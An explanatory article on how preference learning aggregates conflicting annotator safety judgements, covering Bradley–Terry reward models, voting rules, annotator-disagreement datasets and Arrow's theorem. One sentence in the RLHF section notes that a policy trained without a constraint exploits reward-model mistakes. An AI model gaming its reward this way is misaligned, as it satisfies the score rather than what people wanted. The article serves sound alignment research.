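# Aggregating conflicting safety judgements in preference learning: the axiomatic approach

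## What is aggregated when a model learns from safety judgements

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's judgements about its outputs. Developers of chat assistants rely on it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as safety. The annotators who supply these judgements often disagree about what is safe, but the model still has to give some answer to each question. Training therefore needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many opinions into one. Standard training methods contain such a rule whether or not the developers thought about it.

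Researchers who take the axiomatic approach want to make that choice explicitly. They write down conditions that a sensible rule should meet, then work out which rules meet them. They use tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, with voting as its main example. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They start from the premise that once annotators really disagree, fitting a model to their labels is no longer only statistical estimation, because it also sets a trade-off between competing values.

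### From a prompt to a policy

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a prompt that asks for the electrical values needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user may be preparing a fireworks display or planning to hurt someone. OpenAI's model o3, whose safety training had taught it when to refuse, answered in full, but it refused outright when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI trained GPT-5 towards three kinds of response: a full answer (F), a cautious answer (C) that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal (R) that briefly explains why and offers some alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of training research that moves from bare refusals to safe but informative replies, like C.

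Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference learning, has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they show annotators two responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and use these comparison labels to train a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Finally, the language model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained in this last step is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.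 Some related methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.

The step from comparisons to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The model then gives the chance that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If y scores 2 and y′ scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Training runs this in reverse: it searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose that 51 of 100 annotators prefer y and 49 prefer y′. Taken alone, this pair fits best with a score difference of ln(51/49), about 0.04. The same 0.04 would come out if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and chose almost at random, or if two camps of 51 and 49 held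 firm and opposite views. Nothing in the formula records which of these happened. (Over many responses, the fitting procedure acts as a particular voting rule.)

In the last step the policy, written π, has to earn a high average score without moving too far from the model that it started as:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_start).

The average runs over prompts x and over the responses y that the policy produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the starting model. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximise its score without a constraint ends up exploiting its mistakes. In Lambert's notation, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Halpern and colleagues write 1/β in the same place,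 so in their survey a larger β allows more drift.

The size of β also determines how strongly a narrow split among annotators affects the policy. If training finds the exact optimum, the policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model gives equal probability to the two responses whose scores differ by 0.04, the policy chooses between them at about 60 to 40 when β is 0.1, and about 98 to 2 when β is 0.01. At the lower β, the model almost always chooses the response that only 51% of annotators preferred, even though the reward model made no error.

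### What annotators supply

Real safety labels are less precise than the formulas suggest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected them for an early assistant. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and at each turn picked the more harmful of two responses. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, covering helpfulness as well as harm, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Neither figure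 measures agreement on safety alone, but both show substantial disagreement for an aggregation rule to resolve.

A comparison of two responses is the simplest judgement to ask for. A ranking provides several comparisons at once. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Annotators can also give a single response a numerical rating or a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The responses an annotator accepts form that person's approval set. Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings and verdicts too, using a seven-point scale for overall quality and yes-or-no questions such as whether a response gives harmful advice, but they trained the reward model on the rankings. They had tried asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people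 would use the text.

The format of the judgements limits the information available to any later aggregation rule. Someone who ranks F above C above R may find all three acceptable or none of them, and the ranking would be the same. Verdicts show which responses are acceptable but don't rank the accepted ones. Ratings carry the most information, but they require assuming that one person's 7 means roughly what another person's 7 means. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, whether mild or horrified.

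What comes out of the aggregation can differ in kind as well. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the thing a rule selects need not be of the same type as the things people judged. Annotators might compare single responses while the rule returns any of these:

- a ranking of the responses
- a score for each response, as a reward model does
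- a set of responses that the model may give
- a policy, which can spread its probability over several responses

A ranking has to put one response first even when support is almost evenly split. Scores also express how much better one response is than another, and the policy step then uses those differences. A set of allowed responses doesn't determine which of them the model gives. A policy can divide its answers between rival views, at least on prompts where it is acceptable to give different users different answers.

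Some safety signals in current training come from sources other than annotators' comparisons. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The safety score measures how well the response complies with a written content policy. A clear violation has a safety score of 0, so its combined score is 0 however helpful it is. Disagreement remains, but it moves to an earlier stage, when somebody decides what the policy forbids. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people with different views also have to agree on what goes into a "constitution", the list of written principles that some developers train on.

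### Three responses and three winners

A small invented example shows how much depends on the rule. One hundred annotators consider the fireworks prompt and the responses F, C and R. They fall into three groups, and each group places a value between 0 and 1 on each response. The 51 people in group A think that a hobbyist who gets no figures will guess them, so they regard the full answer as best and the cautious one as nearly as good. The 30 people in group B think the figures are dangerous in the wrong hands and favour general guidance. The 19 people in group D consider any help with such a request unsafe. (There is no group C, to keep the letter for the cautious answer.)

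| | Full answer F | Cautious answer C | Refusal R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (51 people) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Group B (30 people) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Group D (19 people) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.54 | 0.778 | 0.472 |
| Lowest value in any group | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each person approves of the responses they value at 0.5 or more. Group A therefore approves of F and C, group B approves of C and R, and group D approves only of R.

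Pairwise majority voting picks F. Group A prefers F to both C and R, and the other two groups prefer both C and R to F, so F wins each contest by 51 to 49. A response that beats every other one in pairwise contests is a Condorcet winner. The rule needs only comparisons and gives each person the same weight. It does not account for the fact that group A would lose only 0.1 by moving from F to C, while group B would gain 0.9.

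A rule that chooses the highest average value picks C by a wide margin, with an average of (51 × 0.9 + 30 × 1 + 19 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.778. The rule uses those strengths of feeling, but it has to assume that the numbers are accurate and mean the same thing in every group. Comparisons could not have supplied these numbers. If group A's value for C fell from 0.9 to 0.4, every annotator would still rank the responses the same way, but the average for C would fall to 0.523 and F would overtake it.

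Suppose instead that the designers want to avoid giving any group a response it considers terrible. They find the lowest value any group gives each response and choose the response whose lowest value is highest. This is R, whose lowest value is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for C and 0 for F. Choosing R protects group D, but 81 of the 100 people prefer C. The choice also depends on a difference of 0.1 between ratings that different people gave, which is a weak basis for it.

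None of these rules is unusual, and such conflicts don't require some rules to use ratings and others comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 ranked ballots over three options, in which three well-known voting methods, all using only the rankings, each put a different option first.

The example simplifies practice by having all 100 people judge all three responses. In RLHF, each annotator sees a small share of the responses, few annotators see any given response, and the reward model must score text that nobody has judged. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists these among the main differences between RLHF and an election, where the candidates are fixed and each voter can rank them all.

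### Axioms and predictive accuracy

Machine-learning researchers normally judge a reward model by its predictive accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the annotators used in training. The test shows that the model generalizes to new people from a similar pool, but it gives much less evidence about whether the model handles disagreements between annotators well.

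The three-response example shows why. A reward model that ranks F above C above R matches 51% of annotators on F against C, 51% on F against R and 81% on C against R, an average of 61%. A model that ranks C above F above R averages 60.3%. Less than one percentage point separates the model that ranks the full answer first from the one that ranks the cautious answer first, and noise in a real test could easily hide that gap. The ranking that follows the majority on every pair has the highest accuracy here, so a developer who selects for accuracy has already chosen majority voting over the other rules.

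An axiom is a condition that an aggregation rule must meet for every possible set of judgements. The simplest is unanimity, which requires the collective result to rank one response above another if everyone prefers it. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when two people swap their ballots. Conitzer and colleagues note that anonymity is debatable in AI training, where a developer may have reasons to give experienced evaluators more weight. Another axiom requires that a Condorcet winner, if one exists, always come first. In the example, accepting this axiom means choosing F and giving up both the highest average and the protection of the worst-off group. Unanimity doesn't help in the example because people disagree about the order of every pair of responses.

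Testing accuracy and testing axioms also require different evidence. Accuracy is an average over a sample, so a model can score well while failing badly on a few prompts. An axiom covers all cases, including ones that no dataset contains, so a single counterexample shows that a rule violates it, but only a proof can show that a rule never does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied the axiomatic approach to reward learning, arguing that learning a reward function from many people is largely a problem of preference aggregation. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) combines the two approaches by comparing reward models on how many times their rankings violate unanimity and majority agreement, using synthetic and real preference data. These counts are useful for choosing between models, but a low count on one dataset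 does not guarantee that a model always satisfies the axioms.

Dai and Fleisig see axioms as one approach among several. Developers still need to measure accuracy to know whether a reward model generalises at all, and some classical axioms have no clear meaning for a function that scores unlimited new text. For instance, a condition about which candidate wins first has to be restated as a condition about scores. They argue that axioms are most useful where there is no "ground truth" for annotators to be right or wrong about.

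## Disagreement about safety as error and as difference of values

Dai and Fleisig's advice raises the question of whether safety judgements have a ground truth. Some annotators disagree about safety because they have made a mistake, and others because they hold different values. Pooling many judgements helps correct mistakes but cannot settle a conflict of values, so a developer needs some idea of which kind of disagreement the labels contain.

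### One right answer, seen with noise

Suppose that one of two responses really is safer, but annotators sometimes misjudge which one. Each annotator picks the safer response with the same probability p, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that if p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single annotator, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of annotators grows.

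With p = 0.6, a single annotator is right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 annotators 68%, a majority of 25 about 85% and a majority of 101 about 98%. Accuracy rises because the right answer's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of annotators, while random fluctuation grows only with the square root of that number. Among 101 annotators, an average of 60.6 are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average.

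The theorem depends heavily on its conditions. If p is 0.4, a majority of 101 annotators is right only about 2% of the time. Independence matters as much. If one prompt in ten contains a misleading cue that fools most annotators, the majority will usually get those prompts wrong, and adding annotators makes a wrong majority more likely. People do share errors of this kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudgement of high and low probabilities among the systematic errors that simple noise models leave out. The chance that a user will misuse an answer is usually low, so safety judgements are exposed to errors in judging low probabilities.

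Standard reward learning assumes the noise model. As Halpern and colleagues point out, it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth.

A developer can test the Bradley–Terry version of this assumption, because one set of scores has to fit all the pairs at once. In the three-response example, 51% of annotators prefer the full answer F to the cautious answer C, and 81% prefer C to the refusal R. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain, giving (51/49) × (81/19), or about 4.4, so about 82% should prefer F to R, but only 51% do. A poor fit like this rules out the simplest account, in which everyone judges by the same scores with the same noise, but it doesn't identify the cause.

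### Different values and no hidden answer

In the example, the poor fit arises because the three groups want different things, so there is no hidden answer to find by voting. Recruiting more annotators only gives the developer a more precise estimate of how opinion divides in the population they come from. If two members of group A were replaced with two people who think like group B, F would lose by 49 to 51 instead of winning by 51 to 49. The cautious answer would then win every contest, although nobody would have learnt anything new about fireworks.

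Under the noise model, a minority label is probably a slip that training should smooth out, whereas under the values model the same person would give the same label again after a full discussion of the case. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey research that takes the second view and treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn. They use an invented example to show how pooled data can mislead. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that swaps the two probabilities still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

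### Facts and values in one judgement

A safety judgement usually combines a factual estimate with value judgements. To decide whether a full answer to the fireworks prompt is unsafe, an annotator must estimate how likely the figures are to lead to an injury, which is a factual matter even if nobody knows the true number. The annotator must also judge how bad the injury would be, whether harm to a bystander counts for more than harm to the person who asked, and how much usefulness to honest hobbyists is worth giving up to prevent the injury.

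A simple formula makes the mixture visible. Let q be the chance that a full answer leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened, and let h be the badness of that injury, measured in units of the answer's benefit to an ordinary user. An annotator who weighs costs against benefits will favour withholding the figures when q × h is greater than 1. Here are three invented annotators:

| | Chance of injury q | Badness h | q × h | Verdict |
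|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | Give the figures |
| Ben | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | Withhold them |
| Chloe | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 | Withhold them |

Ben and Chloe supply identical labels, so a dataset of comparisons does not record how their reasons differ. Good evidence that misuse is rarer than Ben thinks would lead him to agree with Ana's verdict, but it would not change the verdict of Chloe, who already agrees with Ana about the odds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more general 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that observed choices fit many combinations of goals and errors equally well, and that favouring the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Researchers who want to separate error from values therefore need to know who made each judgement, or to ask more questions.

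### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure, the percentage of items on which two people give the same label, looks reassuring whenever one label is rare. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) provides a good case to work through. Two people labelled 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. The first marked 161 as harmful and the second 103, and they gave the same label on 92.57% of the pairs. These totals are enough to recover the full table:

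| | Second person: harmful | Second person: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First person: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| First person: not harmful | 10 | 879 |

Two people who assigned labels at random, but at these same rates, would both say "harmful" on 1.5% of pairs and both say "not harmful" on 76.4%, so they would agree on 77.9% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

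κ = (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) ≈ 0.66.

The disagreement looks worse in the table than in the kappa. At least one person called 171 of the pairs harmful, but both did so on only 93 of them, or 54%. The first person alone called 68 pairs harmful, and the second alone called 10 harmful. The first person either had a lower threshold for harm or made many more mistakes. A lower threshold seems more likely, because Google's Gemini model, the third labeller, marked 163 pairs as harmful and agreed more closely with the first person (κ of 0.83) than with the second (0.67). The researchers then used Gemini to label all 42,000 pairs in their collection, so those labels are closer to the first person's idea of harm than to the second's.

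Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to any number of raters and to graded scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

### Who disagrees with whom

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early dataset for studying disagreement about safety. Its 123 raters, all in the United States, each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters across age and ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed a great deal, so gross carelessness is not the main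 explanation. About 60% of their verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these ratings to test whether disagreement follows social groups. They divided the agreement among a group's members by the agreement between those members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. Agreement was 0.218 among White men and 0.173 between White men and other raters, a ratio of 1.26. To test whether chance could produce such a ratio, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated it. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. Several combinations of ethnicity and gender did, but only the ratio for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by almost three to one, compared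 with about two to one among all raters.

That is thin evidence, because the pool contained only nine White men. The ratio can also exceed 1 without any difference of values. If one group's members are more careful than other people, they will agree with each other more than with careless outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues found firmer evidence on a related question in a larger dataset, in which about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. The ratios were 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, and both survived the correction. Yet agreement within those two regions was only about 0.14, so most of the disagreement lies inside the groups.

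Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this research to generated images with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters in 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 or more of them judged each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Overall agreement was 0.24. Black raters in the two younger age groups had the highest ratios of agreement within their group to agreement with outsiders, 1.39 and 1.30, and both ratios remained significant after correction. In a simulation with panels of five raters, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that the remaining raters would probably pass.

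DIVE also contains a rough test of whether raters disagree about facts or values. Raters scored how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. On the personal question, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55. On the question about other people, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.52. Predicting other people's reactions is a factual task, so the smaller differences are consistent with part of the disagreement being about values, though raters may also have converged because they were all imagining the same public. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites similar findings from Ali and colleagues, whose male participants rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than the female participants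 did.

More recent data suggest that demographic traits are a weak guide to what an individual thinks. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%. The 2.3% somewhat understates the role of traits, because much of the variation is between prompts, which rater traits cannot explain. Even so, balancing a pool by age, gender and ethnicity captures only a small part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues also found that safety models predicted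 ratings better after personalisation, so the disagreement cannot all be carelessness, though some of the improvement could come from a habit of using the upper end of the scale.

All three safety datasets concentrate on difficult cases. The DICES conversations were deliberately provocative, Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which earlier raters had split, and Li and colleagues oversampled borderline prompts. Ordinary preference data look different. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2025, examined two general collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second. The researchers then read samples of these cases and coded the causes, allowing several causes per case:

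| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |

Differences in taste explain more of the disagreement between annotators than differences over safety do. Sorting disagreements by cause is itself a judgement, and the coders agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.59), but the broad pattern is clear enough. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most divergence comes from individual preference rather than annotation error, and they train reward models that store a spread of scores. Their table also shows that annotators disagree about how to refuse as well as whether to refuse, which a single "safe" or "unsafe" label would miss.

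### Carelessness and ignorance

Asking the same person the same question twice gives a more direct measure of carelessness than comparing groups. Suppose that everyone has a settled view on each comparison but reports the opposite by accident 10% of the time. A person's two answers will then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two different people who share a view will also match 82% of the time, and two who hold opposite views will match 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Now suppose that different people actually match on 63% of comparisons. If s is the share of cases in which two people hold the same view, then

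0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.63,

which gives s ≈ 0.70. In this invented case, two annotators really hold opposite views about 30% of the time, and carelessness accounts for the rest of the mismatch. One practical problem is that people remember their first answer and repeat it. They then look more careful than they are, and the calculation overstates how often they really differ.

Asking annotators to label the same item again doesn't reveal ignorance, though, and this is the weakest point in the case for treating disagreement as a matter of values. Someone who wrongly believes that the ignition figures are secret, when any hobby manual prints them, will give the same mistaken label every time. Patterns across groups don't settle whether a disagreement is about values either, because groups differ in what they know as well as in what they value. A developer who treats every stable disagreement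 as a difference of values will therefore build some factual errors into the model.

The DICES data give this worry some support. In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations as the crowd, and Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4%. The crowd may have missed dangers that trained people could see. But these experts also define the guidelines that raters work under, so their labels partly measure compliance with a company's policy.

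In DIVE, the raters trained in safety policy may be the ones who lacked relevant knowledge. They often passed images that the diverse raters considered biased, and recognising a demeaning stereotype can take knowledge that members of the targeted group are more likely to have. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic data on the policy-trained raters, so they could not tell whether training or background caused the difference.

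### When experts prefer one thing and rate another

If ignorance were the main problem, having experts make the comparisons should solve it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 language models. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy.

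For about 5,160 comparisons, the researchers could compare a clinician's choice with the same clinician's safety ratings. In 46.0% of them, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, but most of these cases were ties. Clinicians chose the answer they rated safer in 54.0% of comparisons and the one they rated less safe in only 4.0%, so preference and safety rarely conflicted in the way the paper's title suggests. When clinicians rated the two answers differently for harmlessness, they chose the safer one about 93% of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, since people may rate an answer more favourably when they have just chosen it.

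The ties still matter for training, because a comparison label looks the same whether the annotator chose an answer for its safety or for its clear layout, and a reward model learns from both. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. The model that clinicians preferred most had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the model in second place. The models were not all rated on the same cases, so this is weak evidence about the models themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise alignment practice for confusing judgements about a particular norm, such as harmlessness, with overall preferences.

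Elhassan and colleagues respond by letting the safety ratings override the preference. If a clinician chose one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reverse the label. Refitting the Bradley–Terry scores with these labels changed the order of the models. The remedy is blunt because a one-point advantage in harmlessness outweighs any advantage in usefulness. It also leaves the ties unchanged. At the rates the paper reports, it would reverse at most about 6% of the comparisons, and presentation would still decide many of the others.

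The other common reply is to give experts more weight, and the noise model specifies how much. For independent voters with known accuracy p, the best weight for each vote is ln(p / (1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and an annotator who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the expert should prevail over five such annotators even if they all agree. However, the developer needs test questions with known answers to estimate p, and only the factual part of a safety judgement has those. If the developer applies the weight to a whole verdict, the expert also gets more than five times an annotator's weight on how bad an injury is and whose injuries count.

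Asking separate questions avoids this. Specialists could estimate the chance that a full answer leads to an injury, and everyone could say how much that injury matters. Separate questions take more work, though, and the clinical study collected about 14 ratings for every comparison. They also give raters more chances to make mistakes. If a rater answers 16 questions, as in DICES, and wrongly says "yes" 1% of the time, a rule that treats a single "yes" as making a conversation unsafe will mislabel about 15% of safe conversations. Some annotators will also reject the separation because they think it wrong to help a possible attacker whatever the odds.

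When the separation works, it removes only the factual dispute. Ben agrees with Ana once he is told that the true chance of injury is 1 in 10,000. Chloe still thinks the injury is ten times worse than they do, so the developer still needs a rule for combining her judgement with theirs.

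## Arrow's theorem, condition by condition

Majority voting, the obvious rule for combining judgements like these, sometimes produces no ranking. Suppose three new annotators judge the fireworks prompt. The first wants the answer to be as useful as possible. The second favours general guidance and prefers a refusal to the figures. The third prefers a refusal and thinks general guidance is the worst option, because it encourages the user to go ahead and leaves him to guess the figures.

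| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | F | C | R |
| Annotator 2 | C | R | F |
| Annotator 3 | R | F | C |

F beats C by two votes to one, C beats R by two to one, and R beats F by two to one. Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. Whichever response the model gives, two of the three annotators prefer the same alternative.

No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because F would have to score higher than C, C higher than R, and R higher than F. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some set of scores matches the majority on every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also show that if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three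 annotators, three responses and all rankings equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle.

A cycle among ten bad responses is harmless if some other response beats them all. But under the same model, the chance that any response beats all the others also shrinks as the number of responses n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three annotators. Random rankings probably exaggerate the problem, since real annotators agree about much and political scientists have found cycles fairly rare in elections.

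### What the theorem states

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. He listed conditions that a rule for combining rankings might have to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included.
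- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties. Complete means that it compares every pair. Transitive means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
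- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five. With only two options, majority voting meets them easily.

A reward model automatically meets the ordering condition because its numerical scores can always be ranked from highest to lowest. Developers who train a reward model from rankings must therefore give up at least one of the other four conditions.

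### Why the other conditions produce a dictator

The shortest way to prove the theorem is to assume the first four conditions and show that there must be a dictator. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, does this by finding a pivotal voter. Here is his first proof, applied to F, C and R.

1. Suppose that every annotator ranks R either first or last. Then the collective ranking must also put R first or last. Imagine instead that it put F at least as high as R, and R at least as high as C. Now let every annotator who has F above C swap the two. R stays at the end of each person's list, so nobody's preference between R and another response changes, and by independence the collective order of R against F and C stays as it was. By transitivity F still ranks at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to F, so unanimity requires C to rank above F,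 which is a contradiction. The same argument works with F and C exchanged.

2. Start with everyone ranking R last, so that by unanimity the collective ranking puts R last too. Then let the annotators move R to the top of their lists, one after another. When all of them have done so, unanimity puts R first. By step 1, R can never stop in the middle on the way, so it must jump from last to first when one particular annotator moves it. She is the pivotal annotator.

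3. This annotator decides between F and C. Let her rank F above R above C. Everyone who moved R before her keeps it first, everyone after her keeps it last, and all of them order F and C as they please. On F against R, each person's preference is the same as just before her move, when R was collectively last, so F ranks above R. On R against C, each person's preference is the same as just after her move, when R was collectively first, so R ranks above C. By transitivity F ranks above C, although the others may all have preferred C. By independence, F ranks above C whenever she prefers it, and the mirror image of the argument covers the cases where she prefers C.

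4. She also decides the pairs that include R. Repeat steps 2 and 3, this time moving C, and they yield an annotator who decides between F and R. If this were somebody else, the pivotal annotator could not have changed the collective order of F and R in step 2 by moving R alone. Moving F settles the order of C and R in the same way.

In a pool of 100 annotators, then, one person's ranking would become the reward model's ranking even if the other 99 disagreed.

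The proof does not assume that the rule treats all pairs alike, so the theorem would still apply if a developer required a simple majority to rank one cautious answer above another but a two-thirds majority to rank a full answer above a refusal.

### Giving up unanimity or non-dictatorship

A reward model that scores F above C when every annotator judges C better has learnt something that none of them believes.

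There is still a case for overriding unanimity on some prompts. Annotators can share a mistake, as the last section showed, and a company may decide that a refusal ranks above instructions for a nerve agent whatever its crowdworkers say. A fixed order of this kind satisfies independence and non-dictatorship. However, it takes the decision away from the annotators, so it is no help with the prompts on which the developer wanted their judgement. (The economist Amartya Sen showed that unanimity can also conflict with individual rights.)

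Non-dictatorship is a weak demand, because a rule that ignored all but two annotators would satisfy it. It still matters for safety, because under a dictatorial rule one annotator's blind spots would become the model's. Dropping the condition means adopting the view of one expert or one company. This makes the result consistent and may work for factual questions, but it doesn't combine the views of people with different values.

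The non-dictatorship condition concerns what the rule would do with other rankings as well as the actual ones. In the three-response example, majority voting ranks F above C above R, and so does each of the 51 people in group A. None of them is a dictator, because if two other members of the group came to prefer C to F, C would beat F by 51 to 49.

### Giving up independence

Independence requires that the learned order of two responses not depend on which other responses are in the dataset. This matters for safety because a language model generates most of the responses that annotators compare. If independence fails, changing the mix of responses can change how the reward model orders two of them, even if no annotator changes her mind.

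The Borda score shows how. It is the share of comparisons with the other responses that a response wins, averaged across annotators. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard approaches to RLHF use it implicitly. The table gives the scores for the 100 annotators under three different sets of responses. The last row adds a slightly clumsier version of the full answer, which every annotator ranks just below F.

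| Responses compared | F | C | R | Clumsier F | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and C | 0.51 | 0.49 | | | F |
| F, C and R | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.34 | | C |
| F, C, R and clumsier F | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.34 | F |

Adding the refusal moves C to first place, and adding a near-copy of the full answer returns F to first. A starting model that tends to produce many versions of the full answer would push the reward model towards F. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar five-person example for standard RLHF, where an extra option changes which of the original responses earns the highest reward.

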